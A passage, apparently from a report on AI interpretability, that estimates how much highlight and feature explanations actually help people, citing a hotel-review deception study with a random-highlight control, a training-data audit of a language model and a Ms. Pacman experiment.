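In the last row, the highlight contains a little information, but not enough to change the decision, so it adds nothing. A highlight that marks the opponent's paddle equally often in sound and faulty agents also adds nothing. A highlight can add at most 0.60 points, and it can't add any if the person has already run an intervention that identifies every faulty agent.

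Real people may gain less than these figures, or gain for reasons unrelated to the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from highlighting any words at all, perhaps because it made people read more carefully. Researchers who compared highlights only with no highlights would attribute all 10 points to the explanation.

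The method was also applied in an audit to decide whether a language model had trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed the internal features that mattered most. For an ideal reasoner, the value of the explanations stopped rising after three features. Another language model, standing in for a human judge, gained only 2 percentage points in accuracy from three features and 4 from five, well short of what was possible.

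The Ms. Pacman study did not calculate the highest possible score. Its 22.5% result shows that people could not identify the goal from a single highlighted frame, but an ideal reasoner might have failed too. If so, training people to read highlights would not help, and they would need different information, such as a video.
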